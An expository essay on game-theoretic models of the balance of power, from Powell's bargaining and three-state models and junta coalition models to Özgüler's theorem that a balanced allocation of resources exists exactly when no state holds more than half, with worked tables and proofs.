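
Suppose a state holds half of a disputed territory, and a war would do it damage worth a tenth of the territory. If it has a 55 per cent chance of winning everything, war is worth 45 per cent of the territory to it, so it prefers the half it already has. If its chance of winning is 80 per cent, war is worth 70 per cent, and it will threaten to fight unless it gets more. But if it already held 80 per cent, it would have no reason to fight. A very unequal distribution of power can therefore be peaceful if benefits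 are distributed just as unequally.

Even a dissatisfied state does not fight in this model if both sides know each other's payoffs, because they can find a bargain that avoids the losses of war. War requires some uncertainty about how willing the other side is to fight. Powell noted that a two-state model cannot represent arguments about blocking coalitions, which need at least three states. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) later showed that adding a third bargainer makes war possible even when states have no uncertainty and can rely on each other's promises, so the conclusion that some agreement is always better than war depends on there being only two parties.

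Powell modeled three states in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). When one state attacks another, the third can join the weaker side, join the stronger side or wait. Joining the stronger side offers a better chance of winning, but leaves the third state with a powerful partner when the winners divide the gains. Joining the weaker side reverses both effects. A state that waits avoids the losses of fighting, but may later have to face the winner alone. Powell concluded that states have no general tendency to balance.

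This conflicts more directly with Waltz's claim than with Wagner's. In Wagner's game, A helped attack the weakest state until B was about to pass half of all resources, and only then turned on B. Both models allow long periods in which no state balances. They differ on whether states can rely on others to change sides in time, which depends on how quickly a victim's resources pass to its attackers and how well states can protect themselves afterwards.

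### The fear of being next

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a similar problem inside governments in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, several people share power, as in a junta, a small group that has taken over a country. Any coalition stronger than everyone outside it is certain to succeed if it tries to remove the others, but its members cannot make binding promises not to turn on one another afterwards.

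Suppose three members have powers of 5, 4 and 3. If the two strongest remove the weakest, the strongest can then remove its partner. The member with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The member with 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, so nobody attacks anyone. C does not need to give up resources to be safe here, because its enemies cannot trust each other.

Equality removes this protection. If the powers are 4, 3 and 3, the two weaker members can remove the strongest, and each can expect half of the power afterwards, up from 30 per cent. Neither can be sure of defeating the other, so neither has to fear being next.

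With four members, the weakest may be safe because the others need it as a counterweight. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, where the strongest member has slightly less than half the total. If any other member disappeared, even the one with 3, the strongest would outweigh all the rest and could remove them. The three weaker members could defeat the strongest by 21 to 20, but the member with 11 would then outweigh the other two, who have 10 between them. Every possible attack therefore endangers at least one member whose help it needs.

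A small change in the power of the middle states can leave the weakest state defenceless. If the powers are 20, 15, 8 and 2, the three strongest states can remove the fourth and then remain together, because 15 and 8 add up to more than 20. Each of the three gains a larger share of the total power, and none has to fear being removed next.

#### When the stronger side can lose

Polborn and Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt and a co-author at the University of Southern California, asked what happens if the stronger side does not always win. Their model has three players, whose shares of power add up to 1. If they remain at peace, each receives benefits equal to its share. If a side with total strength a attacks a side with total strength d, it wins with probability:

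a^α / (a^α + d^α)

The losers drop out for good. The parameter α determines how much strength affects the chance of winning. As α becomes very large, the stronger side almost always wins, as in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. When α is greater than 1, two players fighting together have a better chance of winning than the sum of their separate chances in a three-sided fight.

A player can propose a joint attack to another player, or start a fight alone and see whether the third player joins in. After a coalition wins, its members can turn on each other. With α above 1, the stronger of two survivors always prefers to fight, because its chance of winning is greater than its share of the power. Every player therefore knows that a successful coalition will end in another fight.

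The threshold of one half still matters now that wars are uncertain. The strongest player prefers fighting both others to peace if it has more than half of the power, but never if it has less. For example, when α is 2, a player with a share of 0.6 who attacks both others wins with a probability of about 0.69, which is better than its peacetime share. A player with a share of 0.4 wins with a probability of only about 0.31.

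Other attacks can still benefit the attackers. Approximate equality is again dangerous, because two players can attack the third and then have nearly equal chances against each other. Suppose the shares are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 and α is 2. If the two weaker players attack the strongest, the weakest has about a 38 per cent chance of ending up with everything, which is better than keeping its 32 per cent share in peace.

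Polborn and Polborn's most important change is to let one player start a fight without asking for help. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, three members with power 5, 4 and 3 were safe because the weakest refused to join an attack on the strongest. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the middle player can attack anyway. The weakest can then no longer choose peace, because whoever wins will attack it next. The table shows each player's chance of ending up with all the power if α is 8, and its share if there is peace.

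| | Weakest (3) | Middle (4) | Strongest (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Middle attacks strongest, weakest joins in | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| Middle attacks strongest, weakest stays out | 3% | 13% | 84% |

The weakest player would much rather have peace, but once the fight has started, it does better by joining the middle player. The middle player knows this and attacks. Polborn and Polborn proved that the middle player attacks whenever the three strengths differ, the strongest has less than half and α is large enough. Fear of being attacked next therefore keeps the peace only if an attacker needs its partner's consent before attacking.

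Stable distributions exist only for intermediate values of α, and require considerable differences in power between all three players. For example, if α is 1.2 and the shares are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.48, no player has a profitable attack and no two players both gain from joining forces. Some of the margins are tiny. The middle player has a 29.7 per cent chance of winning everything as the strongest player's partner, compared with the 30 per cent share it keeps in peace.

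In this model, a third player never joins the stronger side of a fight that has already begun. By waiting, it avoids the risk of dying in the first round, and the weaker side may still win. In Powell's model, states can find it worthwhile to join the stronger side, partly because a war can end with more than one survivor. Whether states bandwagon therefore depends a great deal on whether the winners can all survive.

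Polborn and Polborn had in mind the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death, when Stalin removed his rivals with the help of successive allies and then turned on the allies. They also suggested that Serbia and Austria might have started the First World War expecting Russia and Germany to join once fighting began, even if neither was keen to begin a war itself. But they did not design the model for wars between states. It has no costs of war, and a player who decides not to attack can expect peace from then on. Adding costs might not make peace more likely, because they could discourage the last two survivors from fighting each other, which would make it safer for them to attack the third player in the first place.

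### Two weaker states against a common enemy

Two weaker states can also help each other without attacking as a single force. In *Alliances and strategic advantage in sequential-move contests*, Chang and Sellak studied three identical players who decide how much to spend on arms in a contest for a prize. If all three choose at the same time, each spends two ninths of the prize's value and has an expected gain of one ninth.

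Now suppose that two of them arm first, without coordinating, and the third responds. Each attacker spends about 28 per cent of the prize's value and the defender about 19 per cent, so each attacker is more likely to win than the defender. Chang and Sellak call this a strategic advantage and find that the attackers lose it if they coordinate, because they then spend less. Two defenders facing a single attacker need to coordinate to gain an advantage. Even with their advantage, the uncoordinated attackers are worse off than if all three had moved together, because they expect to gain only about 9 per cent of the prize instead of 11 per cent.

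*Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) models two allies, players 1 and 2, who fight a third player, A, on separate fronts. Each front is a Colonel Blotto game with several battlefields, and each ally cares only about its own front. Before the fighting, one ally can give resources to the other, and A sees the transfer before dividing its forces between the two fronts.

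Even a selfish player may have reason to make such a gift. The gift weakens its own front, but it also makes the other front more dangerous for A, which may respond by moving forces there. Suppose A has 100 units, player 1 has 64 and player 2 has only 4. The two fronts are equally valuable, and each has twenty battlefields. With these numbers, the weaker side on a front can expect to win a share of the battlefields equal to half the ratio of its forces to A's. A does best to divide its forces in proportion to the square roots of its opponents' forces, so it sends 80 units against player 1 and 20 against player 2. Player 1 can then expect to win 40 per cent of its battlefields, and player 2 can expect to win 10 per cent.

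If player 1 gives away 6 units, the two allies have 58 and 10. A now sends about 71 units against player 1 and 29 against player 2. Player 1's expected share rises slightly, to 41 per cent, and player 2's rises to 17 per cent, so player 1 gains from the gift even though it asks for nothing in return. When the fronts have equal value and A remains the stronger side on both, the giver gains only if it has more than about 5.8 times as much as the receiver. If the two allies have similar resources, the giver loses more on its own front than it gains when A moves forces away.

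Kovenock and Roberson suggest that this could explain American Lend-Lease aid to the Soviet Union, estimated at between $9 billion and $11 billion over the four years after Germany invaded in 1941. Germany had to fight on separate fronts, and some historical accounts support the view that the United States did not expect repayment. But the United States also had an obvious interest in Germany's defeat on the Soviet front, so the example is not a clean test of the model. In the model, each ally cares only about its own battlefields, so a gift can benefit the giver only by changing where the enemy, A, directs its forces. If A had to divide its forces before it saw the gift, or at the same time as the gift was made, no selfish ally would gain from making one.

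## 1998: a balanced allocation exists exactly when no state holds more than half

In the coalition models, a state can use all its strength against one target. Burns recognized that a state expecting threats from several directions has to divide its strength, as did Deutsch and Singer. Its rivals have to divide theirs too. Özgüler, Güner and Alemdar worked out when these divisions can match in *Balances of Power from Static Equilibria*, a 1998 report from Bilkent University in Ankara. Özgüler restated the theorem in 2013 with a shorter proof.

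Suppose that each of two or more states has a positive amount of resources and divides it among all the others. A balanced allocation exists if and only if no state is a hegemon, meaning a state with more than half of the total. With two or three states, there is at most one balanced allocation. With four or more, there is exactly one if some state is a near-hegemon, with exactly half of the total, and infinitely many if every state has less than half.

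### The table of allocations

Li and Morse (2018), in *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, use an example of three states with resources of 8, 6 and 4. Suppose that each state divides its resource equally between its two rivals. We can write the result as a table with one row for each state:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
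| State 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| State 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |

Each state's row adds up to its resources, and its column lists everything the other states direct at it. The diagonal is empty because no state directs resources at itself.

This allocation is not balanced, because balance requires the units to match between each pair of states, not just in total. State 1 directs 4 units at state 2, which directs 3 back, so state 1 has a margin of 1. State 2 has 6 units and faces 6 in total, but it directs one too few at state 1 and one too many at state 3.

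In a balanced allocation, a(i,j) equals a(j,i) for every pair of states. The table is then symmetric, which means that each row contains the same numbers as the corresponding column. Only one symmetric table has rows that add up to 8, 6 and 4:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| State 2 | 5 | – | 1 | 6 |
| State 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |

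The theorem therefore gives the possible row totals of a symmetric table with an empty diagonal and no negative numbers.

### Why a hegemon makes balance impossible

Let r1, r2 and so on up to rn be the resources of n states, and suppose that a balanced allocation exists. State 1 directs its whole resource at the others, and they direct the same amounts back:

r1 = a(1,2) + a(1,3) + … + a(1,n)

r1 = a(2,1) + a(3,1) + … + a(n,1)

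No state can direct more at state 1 than its own resource, so a(2,1) is at most r2, a(3,1) is at most r3, and so on. Therefore:

r1 ≤ r2 + r3 + … + rn

The same argument works for every other state, so no state in a balanced allocation can have more than all the others combined. A hegemon has more than that by definition, so a balanced allocation can't exist when there is a hegemon.

If the resources are 11, 6 and 4, for example, state 1 has to direct all 11 units at its two rivals. They have only 10 between them, so at least one of state 1's units is unmatched even if they direct all 10 at state 1.

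The hegemon's margins must add up to at least this surplus, so the largest of them is at least the surplus divided by the number of rivals. Sezer and Özgüler say in *A Dynamic Allocation Scheme for a Multi–agent Nash Equilibrium* that exactly one allocation achieves this minimum. In this example, state 1 directs 6.5 units at state 2 and 4.5 at state 3, which gives it a margin of 0.5 against each. Whether the states would choose that allocation depends on what they want.

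### The solution for three states

It is less obvious that a balanced allocation exists whenever there is no hegemon. With three states, we can find it directly. Özgüler pictures three men who each push the other two, one with each arm. A balanced table contains three unknown amounts, one for each pair of states, and the row totals give three equations:

r1 = a(1,2) + a(1,3)

r2 = a(1,2) + a(2,3)

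r3 = a(1,3) + a(2,3)

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves r1 + r2 − r3 = 2a(1,2). The other two amounts follow in the same way:

a(1,2) = (r1 + r2 − r3)/2

a(1,3) = (r1 + r3 − r2)/2

a(2,3) = (r2 + r3 − r1)/2

Özgüler's manuscript has a misprint in the last formula, which Li and Morse give correctly. The equations have only one solution, so three states never have more than one balanced allocation. None of the three amounts is negative as long as no resource exceeds the sum of the other two. Three rods can form a triangle under almost the same condition, but if one rod is exactly as long as the other two together, they form only a line.

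With resources of 8, 6 and 4, the formulas give allocations of 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying every resource by the same number multiplies every allocation by that number, so Sezer and Özgüler's example of 40, 30 and 20 gives 25, 15 and 5.

Now let state 1 grow while the other two stay the same:

| Resource of state 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 1 and 3 | Between 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
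| 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 6.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Each unit that state 1 gains adds half a unit to each of its fronts and takes half a unit from the front between its rivals. When state 1 has 10 units, states 2 and 3 have nothing left to direct at each other. When it has 11, the formula gives a negative amount for the front between states 2 and 3, which is impossible. State 2 would have to direct 6.5 units at state 1, but it has only 6.

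In this example, if states 2 and 3 each match the resources state 1 directs at them, their rivalry with each other has to shrink as state 1 grows, even though they have not formed an alliance.

The theorem does not predict that states will reach the balanced allocation. *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments* (Li, Morse and colleagues, 2017) restates the condition for countries that are all adversaries, also with resources of 8, 6 and 4. In its game, where countries have different preferences, any one of the three can be the only survivor, even the one with 4 units if the other two use up their resources against each other.

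### Building a balanced table for any number of states

The proof for larger systems uses induction. It shows that if every system of a given size without a hegemon has a balanced allocation, so does every system without a hegemon that has one more state. The result holds for three states, so it also holds for four, five and so on.

Li and Morse's version is the simplest. They number the states from strongest to weakest and suppose there are at least four. The weakest state directs its whole resource, rn, at the strongest, which directs the same amount back. This leaves the weakest state with nothing and the strongest with r1 − rn for its other rivals.

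We now have to check that there is still no hegemon among the remaining n − 1 states. For the strongest state, we know that r1 was at most r2 + r3 + … + rn. Subtracting rn from both sides gives:

r1 − rn ≤ r2 + r3 + … + r(n−1)

For state 2, the danger is that state 1 has now lost too much. State 2 was no stronger than state 1 to begin with, however, and state 3 has at least as much as state 1 has just used up, so:

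r2 ≤ r1 ≤ (r1 − rn) + r3

The same reasoning, with state 2 in place of state 3, shows that no other state is a hegemon. The smaller system therefore has no hegemon, so by assumption it has a balanced allocation. Adding back the front between the strongest and the weakest state completes the table for all n states.

The induction starts at three states because the inductive step removes the weakest state and requires at least three others to remain. Removing the weakest of three states would leave two, which can balance only if they have exactly equal resources.

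Özgüler's example of four states with resources of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 shows how the construction works. State 4 directs all 0.7 at state 1 and gets 0.7 back, which leaves 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 for the first three states. The three-state formulas give:

a(1,2) = (0.3 + 0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2

a(1,3) = (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1

a(2,3) = (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.7

State 1 is the strongest of the four, but it has only 0.3 left for states 2 and 3, which direct most of their strength at each other.

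The method gives an even more lopsided result when the states are equal. If four states have 6 units each, states 1 and 4 direct all their units at each other, and so do states 2 and 3. This allocation is balanced, but it splits the states into two separate pairs. The same four states could also balance by directing 2 units at each rival, as we saw with Burns's even numbers.

Özgüler's induction produces every balanced allocation because the weakest state can spread its resource over all its rivals. Li and Morse's step is the special case in which the weakest state directs its whole resource at the strongest.

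### Why four states have infinitely many solutions

Four states form six pairs, so a balanced table contains six unknown amounts, but there are only four row totals. This leaves two amounts free. Let x be what states 2 and 4 direct at each other, and y what states 3 and 4 direct at each other. Özgüler's formulas then determine the other four amounts. The last three columns apply them to the same example:

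| Front | Formula | Resources 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | x = y = 0 | x = y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (r1 + r2 − r3 − r4)/2 + y | 0.2 + y | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | (r1 + r3 − r2 − r4)/2 + x | 0.1 + x | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 4 | r4 − x − y | 0.7 − x − y | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | (r2 + r3 + r4 − r1)/2 − x − y | 0.7 − x − y | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 4 | x | x | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | y | y | 0 | 0.2 |

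The formulas assume that the states are numbered from strongest to weakest. Neither x nor y can be negative, and their sum can't be so large that another amount becomes negative:

x + y ≤ the smaller of r4 and (r2 + r3 + r4 − r1)/2

In this example, both limits are 0.7. Each choice of x and y within the limit gives a different balanced allocation. With x = y = 0, we get the table from the induction. With x = y = 0.2, every state directs something at every other, and the strengths are much more evenly spread:

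| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| State 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.7 |

Four states arranged in a ring show where the freedom comes from. States 1 and 2 each direct a little more at the other, and so do states 3 and 4. To compensate, states 2 and 3 each direct the same amount less at the other, and so do states 4 and 1. Each state has moved resources from one neighbour to the other, so its total is unchanged and every front still matches. Three states cannot do this, because if states 1 and 2 direct more at each other, both must direct less at state 3, which would then have more resources than the other two direct at it.

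With four states, the resources therefore constrain the individual fronts much less. In the example, states 1 and 2 could each direct as little as 0.2 at the other or as much as 0.9, which is state 2's entire resource. A system of n states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n row totals, which leaves n(n − 3)/2 amounts free, or 5 for five states and 20 for eight.

### Why a near-hegemon draws everyone's whole resource

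This freedom disappears as one state approaches half of the total. Sezer and Özgüler use an example with resources of 50, 40, 30 and 10. If the strongest state grows and the others do not, the limit on x + y changes as follows:

| Resource of the strongest state | Total of the other three | Limit on x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 10 |
| 60 | 80 | 10 |
| 70 | 80 | 5 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 80 | No balanced allocation |

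The weakest state's 10 units set the limit until the strongest state has more than 60, so its growth up to that point makes no difference. Beyond 60, the strongest state's own size sets the limit. At 80 it is a near-hegemon, and only one balanced allocation remains, in which the other states direct 40, 30 and 10 units at it and none at one another.

The reason is the same for any number of states. A near-hegemon directs as much at the others as they have in total, so they can match it only by directing everything they have at it. If two of them direct even one unit at each other, the near-hegemon has a positive margin against at least one state.

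Niou and Ordeshook's distribution of 6, 4 and 2, in which no resources can change hands, also contains a near-hegemon. In Özgüler's model a balanced allocation still exists, but the two weaker states can maintain it only if they have no quarrel with each other.

### Resources that come in whole units

Özgüler assumes that states can divide their resources as finely as they like. If they can only assign whole units, such as ships or divisions, a balanced allocation requires one more condition.

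We can draw each state as a point and link two points once for each unit that the two states direct at each other. The number of links at each point must equal that state's resource. *On connected degree sequences* (2015) states a theorem by Hakimi that such a drawing is possible exactly when the largest resource is no greater than the sum of the others and the total is even. The first condition means that there is no hegemon. The second is necessary because every link uses one unit from each of two states.

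*Connectedness matters* (2020) describes a way to make the drawing one link at a time: each step takes any state that has units left and links it to whichever other state has the most left. If a solution exists at the start, this method always finds one. With 8, 6 and 4 units, nine links use up all 18, and the result is again 5, 3 and 1. The method works because it uses up the largest states' units before any state can have more left than the others combined.

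Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, handle an odd total by setting aside one unit from each of the three strongest states and balancing what remains. For three states with 5, 4 and 4 units, the three-state formulas give 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which are not whole numbers. Setting aside one unit each leaves 4, 3 and 3, for which the formulas give 2, 2 and 1. State 1 then adds its spare unit against state 2, state 2 against state 3, and state 3 against state 1.

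Each state is now one unit ahead on one front and one unit behind on the other, so the total resources it faces equal its own. A one-unit difference matters little for an army of a million soldiers, but it could matter for states with only a few aircraft carriers.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof that a hegemon rules out balance depends on assuming that states keep nothing at home. If state 1 has 11 units and its rivals have 6 and 4, it could direct 6 and 4 at them and keep one unit at home, making every margin zero. Zhang and colleagues allow such reserves, and in their model a symmetric table always exists, if only because every state could keep all its resources at home.

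Calling this a balance in the same sense would be misleading, because the hegemon could move its reserve to either front and neither rival would have anything left to respond with. Under the assumption, this advantage has to appear in the margins. More seriously, the resource might not stay fixed. Özgüler assumes that a state's domestic consumption stays roughly constant over the period, but a government that can quickly convert civilian industry to military production may go from less than half of the total to more than half within a year.

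The theorem also assumes that every two states are rivals. Suppose again that the resources are 8, 6 and 4, but that states 2 and 3 are friends and direct nothing at each other. Together they have 10 units to direct at state 1, which has only 8 to direct back, so there is no balanced allocation even though there is no hegemon. Li and Morse proved that, for any pattern of friends and enemies, a balanced allocation can exist only if each state with enemies has no more resources than its enemies combined. This example meets that requirement but has no balanced allocation, so the exact condition has to depend on who is hostile to whom.

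Measuring strength with a single number assumes that a unit is worth the same on every front and that a state can use it on only one front at a time. Mobile forces violate the second assumption. Suppose 3 of state 1's 8 units can reach either front in time, and both rivals prepare for them. Together, the rivals then face 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 units but have only 10. Özgüler suggests counting man-hours, which avoids this double counting, but a rival that fears a surprise attack will care more about which units could arrive than about where they usually are.

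Errors in measuring strength matter most when the strongest state holds close to half of the total. If three states have 8, 6 and 4, state 1 would need 25 per cent more resources to reach half, so a rough estimate is good enough to rule out a hegemon. If they have 10, 6 and 4, state 1 holds exactly half, and even a tiny error in any of the three numbers could change the answer.

### Who counts as a member of the system

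Whether a state is a hegemon also depends on which other states are in the system. With resources of 11, 6 and 4, state 1 is a hegemon by one unit. If a fourth state with 1 unit joins as another rival, state 1 becomes a near-hegemon, and a balanced allocation exists only if all three of the others direct everything at it. If the newcomer has 2 units, the total is 23 and state 1 holds slightly less than half. One balanced allocation then looks like this:

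| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 11 |
| State 2 | 5.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| State 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 4 |
| State 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

The newcomer makes balance possible even though it holds less than a tenth of all resources. It has to direct at least 1.5 of its 2 units at state 1, leaving at most 0.5 for use against the other two states. Otherwise the three together could not match state 1. In the coalition models, by contrast, the smallest of four states with resources of 4, 4, 3 and 1 was dispensable.

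Leaving states out has the opposite effect. The strongest state becomes a hegemon when the states left out have more combined resources than the margin by which all its rivals together outweigh it. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, that margin is 2, so leaving out the state with 4 makes the strongest a hegemon. With 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the margin is 1.4, so leaving out any one of the three weaker states doesn't create a hegemon, but leaving out any two does.

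By military spending in 2025, the United States is a hegemon among the five largest spenders but not among the ten largest. However, several of the five added countries are American allies. The theorem treats every state in the system as a rival, so including them would make a balance look possible even if none of them would direct any resources against the United States.

Treating several states as one can also create a hegemon. If the states with 6 and 4 units act as a single state, they hold 10 of the 18 units, which is more than half, so no balanced allocation exists. The theorem doesn't specify when an alliance is close enough to count as one state, or which distant countries belong in the system. Anyone who applies it has to settle both questions before measuring resources, and the answers can determine whether there is a hegemon.

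## 2000 to 2013: how the outcome depends on what states want

Without a hegemon, rivals can match each other on every front, but the 1998 theorem doesn't show that they would choose to. A state with 8 units may be able to match its rivals by directing 5 at one and 3 at the other, and still prefer a different division. To predict its choice, we need to know its payoff, meaning how it weighs an advantage on one front against a disadvantage on another. Özgüler, Güner and Alemdar worked out what states would choose under one payoff in *Structure of Multipolar International Systems* (2000), and Özgüler did the same for three more in 2013.

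### The four payoffs

In the formulas below, m is a state's margin against one rival, and min(0, m) equals m when m is negative and zero otherwise. The last two columns apply each formula to a state with three rivals.

| What the state wants | Payoff | Margins 3, −1, −2 | Margins 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total insecurity | sum of min(0, m) over all rivals | −3 | 0 |
| Smallest worst insecurity | min(0, smallest m) | −2 | 0 |
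| Least distance to security | −√(sum of min(0, m)² over all rivals) | −2.24 | 0 |
| Largest worst margin | smallest m | −2 | 1 |

The first three payoffs never exceed zero, so a state that uses one of them is content once no rival is ahead of it. Özgüler calls such states modest. A state with the worst-margin payoff keeps trying to improve its weakest front even when it is ahead everywhere. Özgüler calls it ambitious, but admits the word may be unfair, since a merely cautious government might want a positive margin in case it has miscounted.

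Özgüler calls a state *advantaged* if its resource is at least as large as the total the other states direct at it, and *disadvantaged* if its resource is smaller. A modest state that is advantaged can match every rival and is indifferent to how it allocates what remains. A disadvantaged state cannot match them all, so it has to choose which rivals to fall short against.

In one of Özgüler's examples, a state has 20 units and seven rivals, which direct 21, 16, 13, 4, 3, 1 and 0 units at it. These add up to 58, so the state is 38 units short. If it cares only about total insecurity, any split of its 20 units is a best response as long as it doesn't direct more at a rival than that rival directs at it. It could direct all 20 at the first rival and leave the other six unopposed. If it wants its worst insecurity to be as small as possible, its only best response is to direct 11, 6 and 3 units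 at the three most threatening rivals and nothing at the others. It is then 10 units behind each of those three and at most 4 behind any other.

The distance payoff leads to the same response, because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. So the second and third payoffs have the same equilibria.

### How modest states can end up dominating others

A balanced allocation is a Nash equilibrium under all three modest payoffs, because it gives every state a payoff of zero and none can get more. This remains true even if the states have different modest payoffs. But in other equilibria, some states are ahead of others.

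In a *partitioned equilibrium*, the states fall into two groups. All margins inside each group are zero. No member of the first group is behind any member of the second, and at least one is ahead. Özgüler gives this example:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0 | 0.8 |
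| State 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0.7 |

The two weakest states, 3 and 4, are each 0.1 units ahead of both stronger states, 1 and 2, which each direct 0.4 units at the other. If every state wants to minimize its total insecurity, none has a reason to change this allocation. State 1 faces 1.2 units and has only 1, so its total insecurity is at least 0.2 however it divides its resource. Moving 0.1 from state 2 to state 3 would close its gap with state 3 but open an equal one with state 2. States 3 and 4 are not behind anyone, so they have no insecurity to reduce.

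A state can therefore profit from a quarrel between its rivals, and some rulers have tried to start one. Li and Morse give the example of Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she wanted to involve Vienna and Berlin in French affairs so that she would be free to act.

This equilibrium disappears if the states care about their worst insecurity. State 1 can reduce its worst shortfall from 0.1 to about 0.07 by moving some of the resources it directs at state 2 to its other two fronts. State 2 can then do the same. The two keep withdrawing resources from their common front until each directs only 0.2 at the other, at which point every margin in the system is zero.

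The second and third payoffs still allow a narrower kind of domination, which Özgüler calls a *dominant equilibrium*. The states on the losing side direct nothing at each other, and each keeps its largest shortfall as small as it can. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, one such equilibrium is:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| State 2 | 4 | – | 2 | 6 |
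| State 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |

State 3 has only 4 units against 6 and is 1 unit behind on each front. It could reduce one shortfall only by increasing the other. States 1 and 2 match each other and are both ahead of state 3, so they are content. Özgüler calls them an alliance, but they need no agreement. Each directs so few units at the other that it has enough left to outmatch state 3.

In a dominant equilibrium, the states that come out ahead together hold more than half of all resources. States 3 and 4 in the partitioned example held less than half, with 1.5 of the 3.4 units. Equal strength does not protect a state from two others that concentrate on it. If three states have 4 units each, two of them can direct 1 unit at each other and 3 at the third, which has only 2 units to direct at each of them.

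### Why ambitious states end up in balance

Now suppose all states have the worst-margin payoff. In the last table, state 1 has a margin of 0 against state 2 and 1 against state 3, so its worst margin is 0. If it moves half a unit of its resources from use against state 3 to use against state 2, its margin becomes 0.5 against both. State 2 is then half a unit behind state 1 and has to respond, so the two states that were content to dominate state 3 now compete with each other.

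The 2000 result is that, without a hegemon, any equilibrium of this competition is a balanced allocation. The proof relies on how ambitious states best respond to their rivals' allocations. An advantaged state does best to spread its surplus equally, so that it has the same margin, zero or more, against every rival. A disadvantaged state does best when it is ahead of no one, because it can move any excess to a front where it is behind.

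Suppose that in some equilibrium a state A is ahead of at least one other state. A is then advantaged, so it has the same positive margin against every other state. Because an advantaged state is never behind, the others must all be disadvantaged, and none of them is ahead of another. If two of them directed resources at each other, either could do better by moving some to its front with A, where it is behind. They therefore all direct everything they have at A, and A still has a margin over each. This is possible only if A has more resources than all the others combined, which makes it a hegemon. Without a hegemon, no state can be behind in equilibrium, and every margin is zero.

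Özgüler illustrates the process with four states that have resources of 1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. States 1 and 2 start out dominating the other two, with a lead of 0.03 over each. State 3 directs 0.52 units at state 1 and 0.38 at state 2, state 4 directs 0.38 and 0.32, and neither changes its allocation. States 1 and 2 take turns making their best response:

| | 1 directs at 2 | 2 directs at 1 | Lead of 1 over 3 and 4 | Lead of 2 over 3 and 4 |
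|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| State 1 adjusts | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| State 2 adjusts | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| State 1 adjusts | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| End | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

Each adjustment takes resources away from the fronts with states 3 and 4. By the end, the allies direct two and a half times as much at each other as they did at the start, and they have lost their lead over the others.

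Özgüler attributes this to the allies' greed and concludes that ambition does not necessarily make states better off. But the allies are no worse off by their own standard, because the worst margin of each was zero at the start, on the front between them, and is zero at the end. They have lost only their lead over states 3 and 4, which does not affect their payoff as long as their margin on another front is smaller.

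Oddly, a state with the worst-margin payoff would rather be 0.1 ahead of every rival than level with one and 5 units ahead of all the others. A government that preferred the larger lead might ally with the rival it was level with and leave it alone, and the domination of the others could last. If states weighted all their margins equally and cared only about the sum, every possible allocation would be an equilibrium, because a state cannot change that sum by dividing its resource differently. The prediction of balance therefore depends on states caring most about their weakest front.

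### The equilibrium under a hegemon

By the 1998 theorem, a hegemon rules out a balanced allocation, but a Nash equilibrium still exists under each of the four payoffs.

Under the worst-margin payoff, there is exactly one. All the other states direct everything they have at the hegemon, which matches each of them and divides its surplus equally among the fronts. If the hegemon has r1 units, the others have R in total and there are n states, its margin over each rival is:

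(r1 − R)/(n − 1)

With resources of 11, 6 and 4, the result is the allocation we saw earlier. The hegemon directs 6.5 units at state 2 and 4.5 at state 3, which puts it 0.5 ahead of each. If it moved anything from one front to the other, its worst margin would fall. If state 2 moved 1 unit from the hegemon to state 3, it would be 1.5 units behind the hegemon instead of 0.5. State 3 has no better choice either, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

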